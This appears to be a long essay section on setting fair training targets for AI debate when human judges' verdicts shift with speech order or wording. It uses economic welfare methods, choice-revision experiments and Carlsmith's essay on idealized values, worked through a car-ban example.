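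An earlier design lets debaters reply to each other directly without either side moving second. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles. They worried that moving first or last could give a debater an advantage. They also noticed that one debater could control how the judge approached the question, leaving the other to attack a misleading breakdown of it.

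In their revised format, both debaters write their arguments at the same time, then write their objections to each other's arguments at the same time. Every argument can therefore receive a direct reply, and neither debater sees more than the other before writing. A trainer could use a replay swap at both steps. A debater can also question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answer, which makes it harder for the opponent to change its claims later.

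The symmetry doesn't last the whole debate. Each debater can accept or challenge an objection, and the next round focuses on one challenged objection. One side then defends a claim while the other objects to it, so the roles are fixed again. To make the test deliberately hard, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. They also told the judge that exactly one debater was trying to be truthful. Neither rule works for the car ban, where both sides may be sincere and nobody can say in advance which is wrong. A trainer could instead pursue one objection from each side. Each side would then defend one claim and attack another, and the judge would read two final rounds instead of one.

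## Preferences from choices that depend on framing: two methods from economics

People may remember their first verdict, so a trainer who relies on human judges will often have only one verdict from each person, given in one order. Economists face a similar problem. More employees join a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up, so their choices alone don't show how many of them want the pension.

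Economists have proposed two methods that could help. One accepts a preference only where a person's choices never conflict. The other estimates what the consistent people in a group prefer, without identifying who they are.

### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe every choice by the available options and the conditions under which the person chooses. An "ancillary condition" is a feature of the choice situation that may affect the choice but should be irrelevant to someone evaluating the options on the person's behalf. Examples include when the person chooses and how the options are presented. In the car-ban debate, the options are the ban and the present arrangement, and the order of the speeches is an ancillary condition.

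An option *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the conditions and the other options. Bernheim and Rangel call this relation *P*\*. A judge who supports the ban in one order and opposes it in the other has no unambiguous choice between the two policies.

The relation has no cycles. Suppose a judge unambiguously chose the ban over a charge for driving into the centre, the charge over the present arrangement, and the present arrangement over the ban. If all three were available, the judge couldn't choose any of them, because the ban would rule out the charge, the charge would rule out the present arrangement, and the present arrangement would rule out the ban. The judge has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible.

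This proof depends on choices from all three options together. If a judge sees only two options at a time, their choices can form a cycle even if order never affects them. Debates between two sides produce only these pairwise choices, so a trainer who uses only such debates loses the guarantee. If the judge then chooses the ban in a three-way debate, the cycle disappears, because the judge has now chosen both the ban and the present arrangement when the other was available, which leaves those two policies unranked.

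Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation can rank more pairs without overruling a choice. If a rule puts *x* above *y* and *P*\* does not, the person must have chosen *y* at least once when *x* was available, and the rule implies that this choice was wrong.

### Why many pairs stay unranked

A single contrary choice leaves a pair unranked, and adding conditions can only increase the number of unranked pairs. In both orders, the judge in the original car-ban example sometimes gives one verdict and sometimes the other, so *P*\* doesn't rank the two policies. A judge who favoured one side 95% of the time would also leave them unranked if the trainer collected enough readings.

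The relation is more useful when the options lie on a scale. Suppose a judge choosing a daily charge for driving into the centre likes $8 best after one order and $12 best after the other. In each order, they like a charge less the further it is from their favourite. So they unambiguously choose $8 over any lower charge and $12 over any higher one. The charges from $8 to $12 remain unranked, but the trainer still learns that $3 and $20 are poor answers.

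Bernheim and Rangel show that as inconsistencies become small, their relation approaches an ordinary preference ranking. A small inconsistency means choosing something close to the best option, such as a charge of $9.90 instead of $10. This result offers little reassurance about a yes-or-no verdict on the ban, because such a verdict can't change by a small amount.

### Excluding mistaken choices

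An economist can rank more pairs of options by excluding conditions in which people make mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding a condition if the person misunderstood the available options, for instance because they overlooked a fact or wrongly predicted the consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping into the road in this way is not evidence that they wanted to be hit.

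Evidence that a choice was a mistake should come from something other than the choice itself. Suppose someone chooses one option after hearing a description and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice based on the spoken description is the better guide to what they prefer. In other cases, a simple test of what the person knows may be enough to identify a mistake.

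Debate researchers can use similar tests, as Liu and colleagues did when they excluded participants who failed a check on the detective story. In the earlier roadworks example, the trainer could ask judges afterwards what was wrong with the opponents' traffic figures. If judges can answer only when they read the warning before the figures, the trainer has a reason to exclude the other order. If they understand the warning equally well in both orders, the test doesn't resolve any conflict between their verdicts.

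Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking the judge which of their conflicting verdicts should count doesn't settle the matter, because the answer is another choice, made under its own conditions. Giving that choice priority requires a justification, and asking the judge to choose again raises the same problem. This challenges any target based on reflective endorsement, although experiments can at least show how people revise their choices when they see the conflict.

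### Does the method assume hidden preferences?

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses an objection from the economist Robert Sugden. Sugden argues that many economists treat people as if they had an inner rational agent with consistent preferences that psychological biases distort, an assumption he finds implausible. He extends this criticism to Bernheim and Rangel because their method ranks options only where choices, once mistakes are removed, do not depend on context.

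Thoma replies that the method does not need hidden preferences. People may start with more basic concerns, such as clean air and shopkeepers' livelihoods, and form an overall preference only when they have to choose. If their choices conflict, there may be no fact about which option serves those concerns better. On this view, leaving the car ban unranked can accurately describe a judge who has no settled opinion.

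This reply relies on Bernheim's later account of preferences. Bernheim writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer agrees with all his earlier positions, but he still defends the framework on a revised basis.

Other economists, such as Manzini and Mariotti (2014) in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, recommend modelling how people reach their choices. Such a model can rank options that *P*\* leaves unranked. In the car-ban example, the log-odds model used earlier estimates that the judge would favour the ban 62% of the time without a position bonus. But as the roadworks example showed, different assumptions about merit and order can produce the same win rates, so the estimate is only as reliable as the model.

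The method is also harder to apply to value questions. Bernheim and Rangel want to respect people's choices when assessing those people's own welfare, but a verdict on the car ban also affects other people. The case for deferring to the judge is therefore weaker, even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

### Finding consistent preferences from one choice each

To apply *P*\* directly, a researcher needs to know how the same person would choose under different conditions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method for cases where each person chooses only once. They use "frame" for any feature, including order, that can affect people's choices but not their preferences. The *Journal of Political Economy* published their article in 2020, but the pension figures here come from the 2018 working paper.

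Now treat the car-ban percentages as shares of two groups of judges. In one group, everyone reads the case for the ban first, and 88% favour it. In the other, everyone reads that case second, and 27% favour it. The method makes four assumptions:

- Order does not affect which policy a judge actually prefers.
- Which order a judge gets is unrelated to how they would choose in either order. Random assignment ensures this.
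- Judges who would give the same verdict in both orders prefer the policy they choose.
- Order pushes all the judges it affects in the same direction. Here, nobody favours the ban only when its case comes second.

Under these assumptions, anyone who favours the ban after reading the case for it second would also favour it after reading that case first. These consistent supporters make up 27% of judges. Anyone who opposes the ban after reading the case for it first would also oppose it in the other order. These consistent opponents make up 12%. The remaining 61% favour the ban only when they read the case for it first.

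Consistent judges are therefore 39% of the total, and 27/39, or about 69%, of them favour the ban. More generally, let *L* be the lower share in favour and *H* the higher share. The share of consistent judges in favour is

*L* / (*L* + 1 − *H*).

The result does not depend on which order produced the higher share, and it treats both sides alike, so it meets the two conditions for a training target set out at the start.

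The preferences of the other 61% remain unknown. Support in the whole group is 27% if none of them really prefers the ban and 88% if all of them do. Recruiting more judges would make the estimates of these two limits more precise but would not bring the limits closer together.

### When some judges go the other way

The fourth assumption is the hardest to check, because nobody observes the same judge in both orders. Suppose 5% of judges favour the ban only when its case comes second. The 27% in favour and the 12% against then both include these judges. Subtracting 5 points from each leaves 22% who consistently support the ban and 7% who consistently oppose it, so support among consistent judges is 76%.

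Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring such people always moves the estimate towards one half. The 69% is therefore a lower limit for consistent judges if the other three assumptions hold. For the whole group, dropping the fourth assumption widens the possible range to 15–100%.

Random inconsistency has a similar effect. If every judge had an 88% chance of favouring the ban in one order and a 27% chance in the other, about 3% of judges would go against the usual direction by chance. Correcting for these judges raises the estimate from 69% to 73%, the share the stable-verdict target gave earlier.

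But judges who are consistent by chance also weaken the third assumption. Suppose 20% of all judges have no preference, toss a coin for each verdict and happen to get the same result both times. On average, they would account for 10 percentage points of the 27% in favour and 10 of the 12% against. That leaves 17% with a settled view in favour and 2% with a settled view against, so about 89% of the judges with settled views would support the ban. The estimate would identify the majority correctly but greatly understate its lead.

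### What the method found about pensions

Goldin and Reck applied their method to enrolment in a 401(k), a workplace pension plan, at a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1% did. The firm then began to enrol new employees unless they opted out, and participation rose to 85.9%.

Given the four assumptions, 49.1% of employees would enrol under either policy and 14.1% would stay out under either, so 63.2% are consistent. Of these, 77.7% prefer to enrol. The standard error is 0.6 percentage points.

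What the data show about all employees depends on further assumptions:

| Assumptions | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three only | 35.0% to 100% |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and consistent employees prefer enrolment at least as often as the others | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and consistent employees have the same preferences as the others | 77.7% |
| All four, and preferences are the same for consistent and inconsistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
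| A model in which employees depart from the default only if the benefit exceeds the effort | 69.2% |

The last three rows each give a single figure, but these figures differ by more than eight points, far more than the standard error of the estimate for consistent employees. The choice of assumption adds more uncertainty here than the sample size does.

Consistent employees seem to differ from the rest. After adjusting for age, race and sex, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. Applying the consistent employees' preferences to everyone would therefore probably overstate how many people wanted the pension.

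Some evidence suggests that the estimates reflect real interests. Employees had to stay for two years to keep the employer's contributions, and groups that were more likely to stay that long were also more likely to prefer enrolment. But the method can't detect a bias that affects people under both policies. For example, it can't distinguish an employee who always stays out because they give too little weight to the future from one who has a good reason to stay out.

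The firm did not assign employees to the policies at random, so the comparison assumes that those hired before and after the change were similar. The two groups did have similar observed characteristics. A debate trainer can make this assumption safer by randomly choosing the order each judge sees.

### Why the method suits human judges

Each judge needs to read the debate only once, so memory of an earlier reading can't affect the verdict. The method also needs no extra verdicts if a trainer is already measuring the order gap. With the 384 people in the earlier calculation, half reading the car-ban debate in each order, the estimate for consistent judges would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

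The stable-verdict target works less well when the two verdicts come from different people, because their agreement doesn't show that either is consistent. Suppose the trainer pairs each judge who read the case for the ban first with one who read it second, and keeps the pairs that agree. If everyone swayed by the order is swayed in the same direction, about seven in ten of the pairs that support the ban include a judge who would have opposed it in the other order.

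Using the formula as a reward requires many verdicts, because each debate needs a panel of judges. With only one verdict in each order, it gives the same result as discarding conflicting verdicts. It may be more practical for labeling a small number of important questions.

The estimate for consistent judges has an advantage over the average verdict if debaters can make their speeches more confusing. Suppose confusion makes half the consistent supporters and half the consistent opponents follow the order instead. The average verdict falls from 57.5% to about 54%, but the estimate remains 69%. A debater could still gain by confusing mainly the other side's supporters.

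### Whose views the consistent judges represent

A judge may be consistent because they weighed the arguments carefully, or because they had made up their mind before reading them. Someone who drives to work in the centre might oppose the ban whatever the debaters say, while someone with no strong opinion might read the arguments closely and still be swayed by their order. So the 69% could mostly reflect how many committed supporters and opponents were on the panel.

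Collecting information about the judges can correct part of this. In another invented example, half the judges drive into the centre and half don't, and their verdicts produce the same overall shares as before:

| Judges | Favour the ban when its case is first | Favour it when its case is second | Consistent | Consistent judges in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 80% | 10% | 30% | 33% |
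| Non-drivers | 96% | 44% | 48% | 92% |
| All | 88% | 27% | 39% | 69% |

Non-drivers are more often consistent, so they are overrepresented in the 69% estimate. Giving drivers and non-drivers equal weight lowers it to 62.5%. This figure describes the whole panel only if, within each group, consistent judges have the same preferences as inconsistent ones. Adjusting for who drives would not correct for differences in how firmly people held their views beforehand.

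Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how strongly the frame affects people without changing what they prefer, for instance by varying the time pressure. Suppose a trainer gives some randomly chosen judges an extra hour, and their support for the ban is 80% in one order and 35% in the other. Consistent judges now make up 55% of the group instead of 39%. The added judges are evenly split between supporters and opponents, at 8 percentage points each, which suggests that the original 69% overstated support among the judges whose answers depended on the order.

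This inference assumes that the extra hour didn't make any consistent judge inconsistent or change anyone's underlying preference. The second assumption is plausible for a choice between familiar products, but an hour's thought about a moral question might well change someone's mind.

A judge's verdict may also not deserve to count at all if order decides it. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preference can stop at the estimate for consistent people. This could decide a referendum on the car ban that required a two-thirds majority. The ban would pass with the 69% support among consistent judges but fail with the average of 57.5%. The 61% who follow the order might reasonably object to losing their vote, especially if they were the ones who came to the debate with an open mind.

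### How to weight different wordings

Equal weights are natural for two orders because the orders are symmetric, but different wordings lack that symmetry. Suppose 88% of judges favour the ban under one wording and 27% under another. Average support is 57.5% with equal weights, but 73% if the more favourable wording counts three times as much.

A trainer could set these weights by accident. If they write three versions of the favourable wording and one of the other, then average over all four, they give the favourable wording three quarters of the weight. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar point about relying on whatever a person chooses most often. Since anyone can invent more variations of a condition, counting conditions doesn't show which choice should prevail.

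Weighting each wording by how often people use it would prevent this, but it would let a successful advertising campaign change the training target. A common wording may also be misleading. Bernheim and Rangel point out that people might understand the options properly only when someone presents them in an unusual way.

The estimate for consistent judges needs no weights, but the trainer still has to decide which wordings to include. Adding paraphrases that produce the same verdicts leaves the estimate at 69%, while adding a wording that changes more judges' verdicts changes it. Suppose only 15% favour the ban under a third wording, and all of them also favour it under the other two. Consistent supporters are now 15% of judges and consistent opponents are still 12%, so the estimate falls to 56%.

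### When do two wordings ask the same question?

All these calculations assume that the wordings describe the same options. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season is not a frame because it affects how much the person enjoys each one, so the two choices don't conflict.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest a test for whether a feature belongs to the option or is an ancillary condition, which is to ask whether it would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour would, so it belongs to the option. The time of the choice would not have the same significance, so it is an ancillary condition. They accept that other analysts may classify features differently, but argue that their method at least shows where the disagreement lies.

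The order of two speeches is usually clearly irrelevant to the choice, since the car ban has the same effects whoever spoke first. It is harder to tell whether a difference in wording is relevant. For example, "Should the city give its central streets back to pedestrians?" and "Should the city stop residents from driving to their own homes?" could both be asked about the same policy. To someone who thinks residents have a right to drive home, the second question includes a moral objection that the first leaves out. Someone who denies that right may see the second question only as loaded language. Treating the two questions as equivalent means taking a position on whether the difference matters morally.

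The same problem can arise with much plainer wording. Bernheim and Rangel's ancillary conditions include labelling an option as the status quo. But if a judge puts the burden of proof on those who want change, a question that doesn't say which policy is already in place omits relevant information.

Before the debate, a trainer could ask supporters and opponents of the ban whether two wordings pose the same question, and average only over wordings that both groups accept as equivalent. This would stop the trainer from imposing their own view of what is morally relevant. But it would probably leave out many wordings that affect verdicts most, because people who disagree about the ban often disagree, for the same reasons, about whether those wordings are equivalent.

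## Asking people to reconsider their conflicting choices

The two methods from economics use choices people have already made to infer what they want. A trainer can also show judges that their verdicts changed with the order, and ask which verdict they stand by. Their answer could be the training target. It could also test the targets that take less work to obtain, because each of them implies a prediction about what those judges will say.

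The closest experiments are about investments and lotteries. In all of them, some people changed a choice after seeing that it conflicted with another, but the share who did varied widely with the experiment's design.

### Investors who saw their own conflicts

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for their retirement. The students saw the same choices in several frames. For instance, one screen showed an investment as a sequence of 50% chances, and another showed the overall probability of each payoff. Students who later returned for a second session had initially made conflicting choices between these two frames 26% of the time.

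The researchers then put each pair of conflicting choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students who thought the choices should match could say which one better represented their preference. They could also change their minds and keep both choices, or reverse both. About half the pairs the students reviewed were placebos, in which their choices already agreed. The placebos showed whether they would change an answer just because someone asked about it.

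The 237 students who came back two to four weeks later went through the procedure twice. They revised conflicting choices to agree 46% of the time, but changed choices that already agreed only 1.9% of the time. Across all the frames, the rate of conflict fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. When students explained a revision, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that the questions had changed what they wanted.

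One kind of conflict persisted, in which students invested differently depending on whether they had reached a decision by turning down a safe option. Its rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end, so some people may really care about what they have given up. Similarly, if judges see that their verdicts differ between two wordings of a value question and still insist that the difference makes sense, a trainer has a reason not to average over those wordings.

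### Where the revised answers landed

The order-averaged target gives each side half the credit when a judge's verdicts conflict. It would match a group of judges' final choices if those with conflicting verdicts chose each side equally often after reconsidering.

The Cornell results give some support to weighting the frames equally when a trainer has no better information. Benjamin and colleagues looked for a frame that predicted the revised choices and found none, even among the simpler frames.

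The revisions leaned towards the riskier option, though, instead of splitting evenly. The researchers explain this with a statistical model in which most students preferred the riskier options all along, but random errors partly hid that preference. They estimate that the variance of these errors fell by about 70% over the two sessions, while the average attitude to risk showed no systematic change. They caution that their conclusion depends on the model being correct. If it is, reconsideration moved the answers away from an even split. Something similar could happen with the car ban, where the judge's position bonus pulls the average verdict towards one half.

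Two older studies, McNeil, Pauker and Tversky (1988) and Druckman (2001), described a risky choice to people in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who took the risk was between the shares for the separate descriptions, though not necessarily near their average. Neither study recorded how the same person chose in each frame, so neither shows how people resolve a conflict between their own choices.

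The revised choices were also less stable than the drop in conflicts suggests. About a fifth of the returning students faced the same amounts of money in both sessions, which were a few weeks apart. Their original choices matched across the two sessions 72.5% of the time, and their final choices only 77.7%. Reconsidered verdicts on a debate would also sometimes flip when repeated, and a trainer would need to measure how often.

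### When people keep the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people would revise choices that broke rules they had accepted. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, chose between lotteries for real money. Before choosing, they could adopt rules that would determine some of their choices. One rule was to pick the same lottery whenever the same pair came up. The researchers also offered a reversed version of each rule, such as picking the other lottery when a pair came up again. Participants adopted the ordinary rules about 85% of the time and the reversed rules about 10% of the time.

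Many then made lottery choices that broke the rules they had adopted. The researchers showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was. They also ran an online version with 500 people, using only the independence rule and its reverse. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into both options should not reverse a preference.

| Rule that the choices broke | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
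|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six ordinary rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Same choice whenever the pair recurs | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, people made changes that left a conflict, or changed both the rule and the lotteries.

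The rule about recurring pairs is the closest to order invariance, since the options stay the same and only the occasion changes. People who broke it usually changed their choices to follow it, and never simply gave up the rule. There were only 52 conflicts, so the evidence is rough, but it suggests that most judges would not want their verdict to depend on the order of the speeches.

In the online results, people changed their choices to fit the reversed rule as often as they did to fit the ordinary one, so some revisions may show only that people go along with whatever rule they are shown. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their lotteries as to drop the independence rule (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often.

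In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the reversed rules had made the ordinary ones look better by comparison. They left out the reversed rules and chose lotteries for which people might have a reason to break a rule, such as avoiding regret. Participants could revisit all the relevant choices, whether or not they conflicted. About a quarter of the observed behaviour was rule-breaking that the researchers could classify clearly. In nearly 70% of those cases, people kept the choices that broke the rule and did not endorse the rule at the end. The researchers counted the rest as mistakes because people had changed their choices and accepted the rule.

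The two studies count different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule, leaving out those most likely to reject it. The reasons available to participants also differed. Someone who breaks a rule to avoid regret can defend the choice, but few judges would defend a verdict by saying that the opponents of the car ban spoke last. Conflicts caused by order should therefore be easier to give up than conflicts caused by wording. But a judge who agrees that order shouldn't matter still has to decide which verdict to keep.

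### Philosophers who were asked to reflect

A target based on reconsideration relies on judges' ability to reflect. Professional philosophers ought to be good at this, and many know the standard moral dilemmas well.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the dilemmas affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of the double effect, which says it is worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the dilemmas in one order, compared with 46% after seeing them in another.

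*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one dilemma, a person diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, the person saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, they rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it followed a dilemma like the one with the hiker.

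The researchers asked half the participants to reflect on arguments on both sides and on other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma. Reflection made them less likely to rate the two actions the same (39% against 54%), but it did not reduce the effect of order.

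Expertise did not reduce order effects either. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion showed order effects at least as large as those of other philosophers, and so did specialists in ethics. Framing also had a strong effect. In a question about a disaster, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the outcomes were worded as deaths, compared with 32% when they were worded as lives saved.

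*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the order effects in philosophers. The evidence for an effect on principles is weaker. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect after one order and 62% after the other, a difference easily explained by chance. But the study differed from the earlier one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original.

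These results don't contradict the Cornell experiment, because the philosophers never saw a conflict in their own answers. Each of them rated a dilemma only once, so the order effect appears only in comparisons between people. Two conflicting verdicts on the same debate give a person something specific to correct, which a general request to reflect does not. The philosophers also spent only about a minute more thinking, although years of familiarity with the dilemmas had not helped either.

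The philosophers' results also show how wanting to be consistent can create an order effect. Participants who had just condemned pushing the hiker tended to give diverting the boxcar a more similar rating. A debate judge could likewise defend their second verdict because it resembles their first.

### A procedure for debate judges

A trainer could combine the useful features of these experiments as follows:

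1. The judge reads the debate in an order chosen at random, gives a verdict and then writes down the reasons for it.
2. A week or more later, the judge reads the same speeches in the opposite order and does the same again.
3. On another day, the judge sees both verdicts and both sets of reasons side by side, and learns that the order of the speeches was different.
4. The judge gives a final verdict for one side, or answers "neither".

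The side in favour would get a reward of 1 if the final verdict supports it, 0 if the verdict supports the opponents, and one half if the verdict is "neither". When the first two verdicts conflict, a trainer needs the extra information from the final one to give a reward other than one half.

This reward is order-invariant only if it doesn't depend on which order the judge saw first. The trainer can't assume this, so half the judges should see each order first to balance any remaining effect.

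Judges should write their reasons after each verdict, because writing them beforehand can change the verdict. Benjamin and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which writing down reasons first reduced framing effects, and in one case eliminated them. Writing reasons first may improve the verdicts, but it would make them hard to compare with verdicts from judges who write nothing.

Judges can also choose "neither" for different reasons. When the Cornell students declined to rank a set of investments, 46% of their explanations were that they didn't know what they preferred, 15% that the options were equally good, and 14% that ranking them was too hard. A reward of one half fits a judge who finds the two cases equally strong, but not one who is tired. The form should offer these answers separately, along with an option for judges who reject both policies.

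### What could go wrong

Judges may repeat their first verdict because they remember it, but a longer delay gives their views time to drift. The trainer should therefore also measure a repeat flip rate by having some judges read the debate twice in the same order with the same delay.

In the lottery experiments, people could please the researchers by removing a conflict. A debate judge has to give a single final answer, so the pressure to look consistent is more likely to affect which answer they give. Some may defend their first verdict to avoid seeming changeable, and others may prefer the second because they have just argued for it. Answering "neither" may look indecisive. Wording can add to the pressure. The Cornell screen told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another. The researchers now recommend "and", because "but" hints at an error.

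The two verdicts also have to appear on the screen in some order. Suppose 69% of judges with conflicting verdicts would support the ban after careful thought, but a fifth of the whole group just pick whichever verdict is on the left. If the trainer randomises the positions, the judges who pick the left split evenly, and the measured share falls to about 65%. Fatigue and guessing also pull it towards 50%. Order-averaging predicts an even split, so careless judges make it look better than it is. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help, because judges with settled views should repeat their answers, while guessers often won't.

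Reconsideration also does little to correct the influence of jargon or padding, which can sway both verdicts the same way and leave no conflict to show the judge. The Cornell students almost never changed choices that already agreed, so showing judges their matching verdicts would probably not help.

Bernheim and Rangel's objection still applies, since the final verdict is also a choice made under particular conditions. Benjamin and colleagues assume that choices made with more thought and fewer errors are a better guide to what people want, but acknowledge that this may not hold if the conditions are only partly improved. The procedure also leaves open whether further reflection would lead every judge to a single endpoint.

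### Testing the cheaper targets

Even if reconsidered verdicts are too expensive for training, a small sample of them can show which cheaper target comes closest. Take 100 judges who read the car-ban debate in both orders. As in the previous section, suppose that 27 support the ban both times, 12 oppose it both times and 61 support it only when its case comes first. The targets differ in what they imply about the 61:

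| Target | Implied support among all 100 | Implied supporters among the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the verdicts | 57.5% | 30 or 31 |
| Log-odds model without the position bonus | 62% | 35 |
| Stable verdicts only, applied to everyone | 69% | 42 |

The last row also gives the prediction of the consistent-judge estimate, if the consistent judges are typical of the rest.

If about 42 of the 61 judges finally support the ban, discarding the conflicting verdicts would have given nearly the right label. If about 30 do, averaging the verdicts would have given the right one. If most answer "neither", the average still gives the right reward, but the stable-verdict target would make the group look more decided than it is. The average alone is not enough to tell which case holds, because it is about the same for 61 undecided judges as for two opposed groups of about 30.

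The test can also show when one order should get more weight. In the earlier roadworks example, equal weights are wrong for that debate if most judges stand by the verdict they gave when they read the warning first, and mention the warning in their reasons.

At the earlier price of $4.50 per reading, two readings cost $9. If the final step takes five minutes at the same hourly rate, it adds $1.50. Some judges will also drop out. In the Cornell experiment, 86% of those invited to a second session returned. If the same share returns for each later session, a trainer needs to start with about 135 judges for 100 to finish. The total cost would be about $1,280 before any control group, compared with $450 for 100 single verdicts.

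A test needs about 55 judges with conflicting verdicts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true share of 69% from an even split. If 61% of judges have such verdicts, about 90 have to finish the procedure, which costs around $1,150. Distinguishing the log-odds model's 58% from an even split takes about 330 such judges and costs around $6,900. If only a fifth of judges had conflicting verdicts, each test would cost about three times as much. "Neither" answers would raise the cost further, because they leave fewer judges on each side to compare.

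One debate wouldn't be enough, because averaging might predict the final verdicts on the car ban but not on euthanasia. A trainer could spread the judges over a range of questions and compare each target's predictions with the final verdicts. If the cheap verdicts come from a language model, the trainer would also have to use the sample to check whether the model agrees with the human judges, because either the model or the target could cause a mismatch.

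The trainer would also need to repeat the test during training. A target that skips reconsideration rewards debaters for speeches that win under it, including speeches that judges would reject if they reconsidered. A target that predicted the final verdicts well on early debates may therefore predict them badly on later ones.

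## When reflection itself depends on order: Carlsmith's argument about idealized values

Asking judges to reconsider their conflicting verdicts makes sense if more thought brings people closer to what they value. In his essay *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions how far reflection can do this. Even someone who reflects for years encounters arguments and experiences in some order. If two orders would lead the same person to different values, reflection can't provide a standard for judging training targets that is independent of order.

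### Values as what an idealized self would want

Carlsmith examines a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which has been roughly his own best guess. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. The idealized version might have all the relevant information, imagine consequences more vividly or have no inconsistent beliefs. "Because" means that the idealized self's attitude makes the thing valuable for the actual person, so the idealized self isn't detecting a value that was already there.

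The view explains, without relying on any outside standard, how people can be wrong about their own values. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. Irving and Askell's ideal judge, who has unlimited knowledge and time, serves a similar purpose in debate.

Alfred's mistake is easy to correct because only his beliefs need to change. Conflicts between values are harder to resolve. Carlsmith imagines a robot with the goal of making paperclips written in one slot of its program. An engineer could give the robot more knowledge and check that the goal in the slot hadn't changed. People have no such slot, and idealization is supposed to turn their conflicting desires and intuitions into coherent values. Nobody can check whether a procedure preserved a person's true values, because on this view their true values are whatever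 the right procedure produces.

Suppose a novel turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. They would call this brainwashing before reading the novel but insight afterwards. Whoever defines the altruist's idealized values has to decide whether the idealized altruist reads the novel.

### Three ways to choose a procedure

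Choosing a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, such as giving them full information, may not remove the dependence on order. Carlsmith thinks that even if a person eventually reads every book, the order in which they read them could change the values they end up with.

In a small invented model, a judge reads both the case for a car ban, worth 3 points, and the case against it, worth 4. The judge gives the first argument its full weight, then halves the weight of any argument against their current view. If the judge reads the case for the ban first, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, and they support it. In the other order, the total is −4 + 1.5 = −2.5, and they oppose it.

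Lukas Gloor, who largely agrees with Carlsmith, suggests a similar mechanism in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. People may become more attached to their principles each time they settle on a view of everything they know so far.

Another option is to use the procedure the person actually favours. But people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about the car ban. Their choice of procedure might depend on the weather, or on which books they read first. They might also reject a procedure they had favoured after learning that it would make them give up something they cherish.

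The last option is to use the procedure that the person's idealized self would favour. This is circular unless someone specifies which idealized self to ask. Requiring that a procedure be approved by the self it produces rules out very little, because brainwashing that made a person care only about paperclips could also make them grateful for it.

Carlsmith's argument casts doubt on whether any procedure has special authority. It doesn't show that different procedures would lead to different values, and he allows that many might converge. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used computer simulations to study people who adjust their principles and particular judgments to fit each other. The simulated process had no unique outcome, but it did increase agreement. We can't infer where actual people would end up from a formal model, or from the order effects in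 philosophers' judgments, which come from a few minutes of thought.

### Small steps that each approve the next

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate paper, replied in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. He agreed that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thought it was a useful heuristic. A person could make one small improvement to their situation, let the improved self choose the next, and so on. Each version of the person approves the next, so nobody has to trust a distant and incomprehensible self all at once. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable version of idealization to have in mind.

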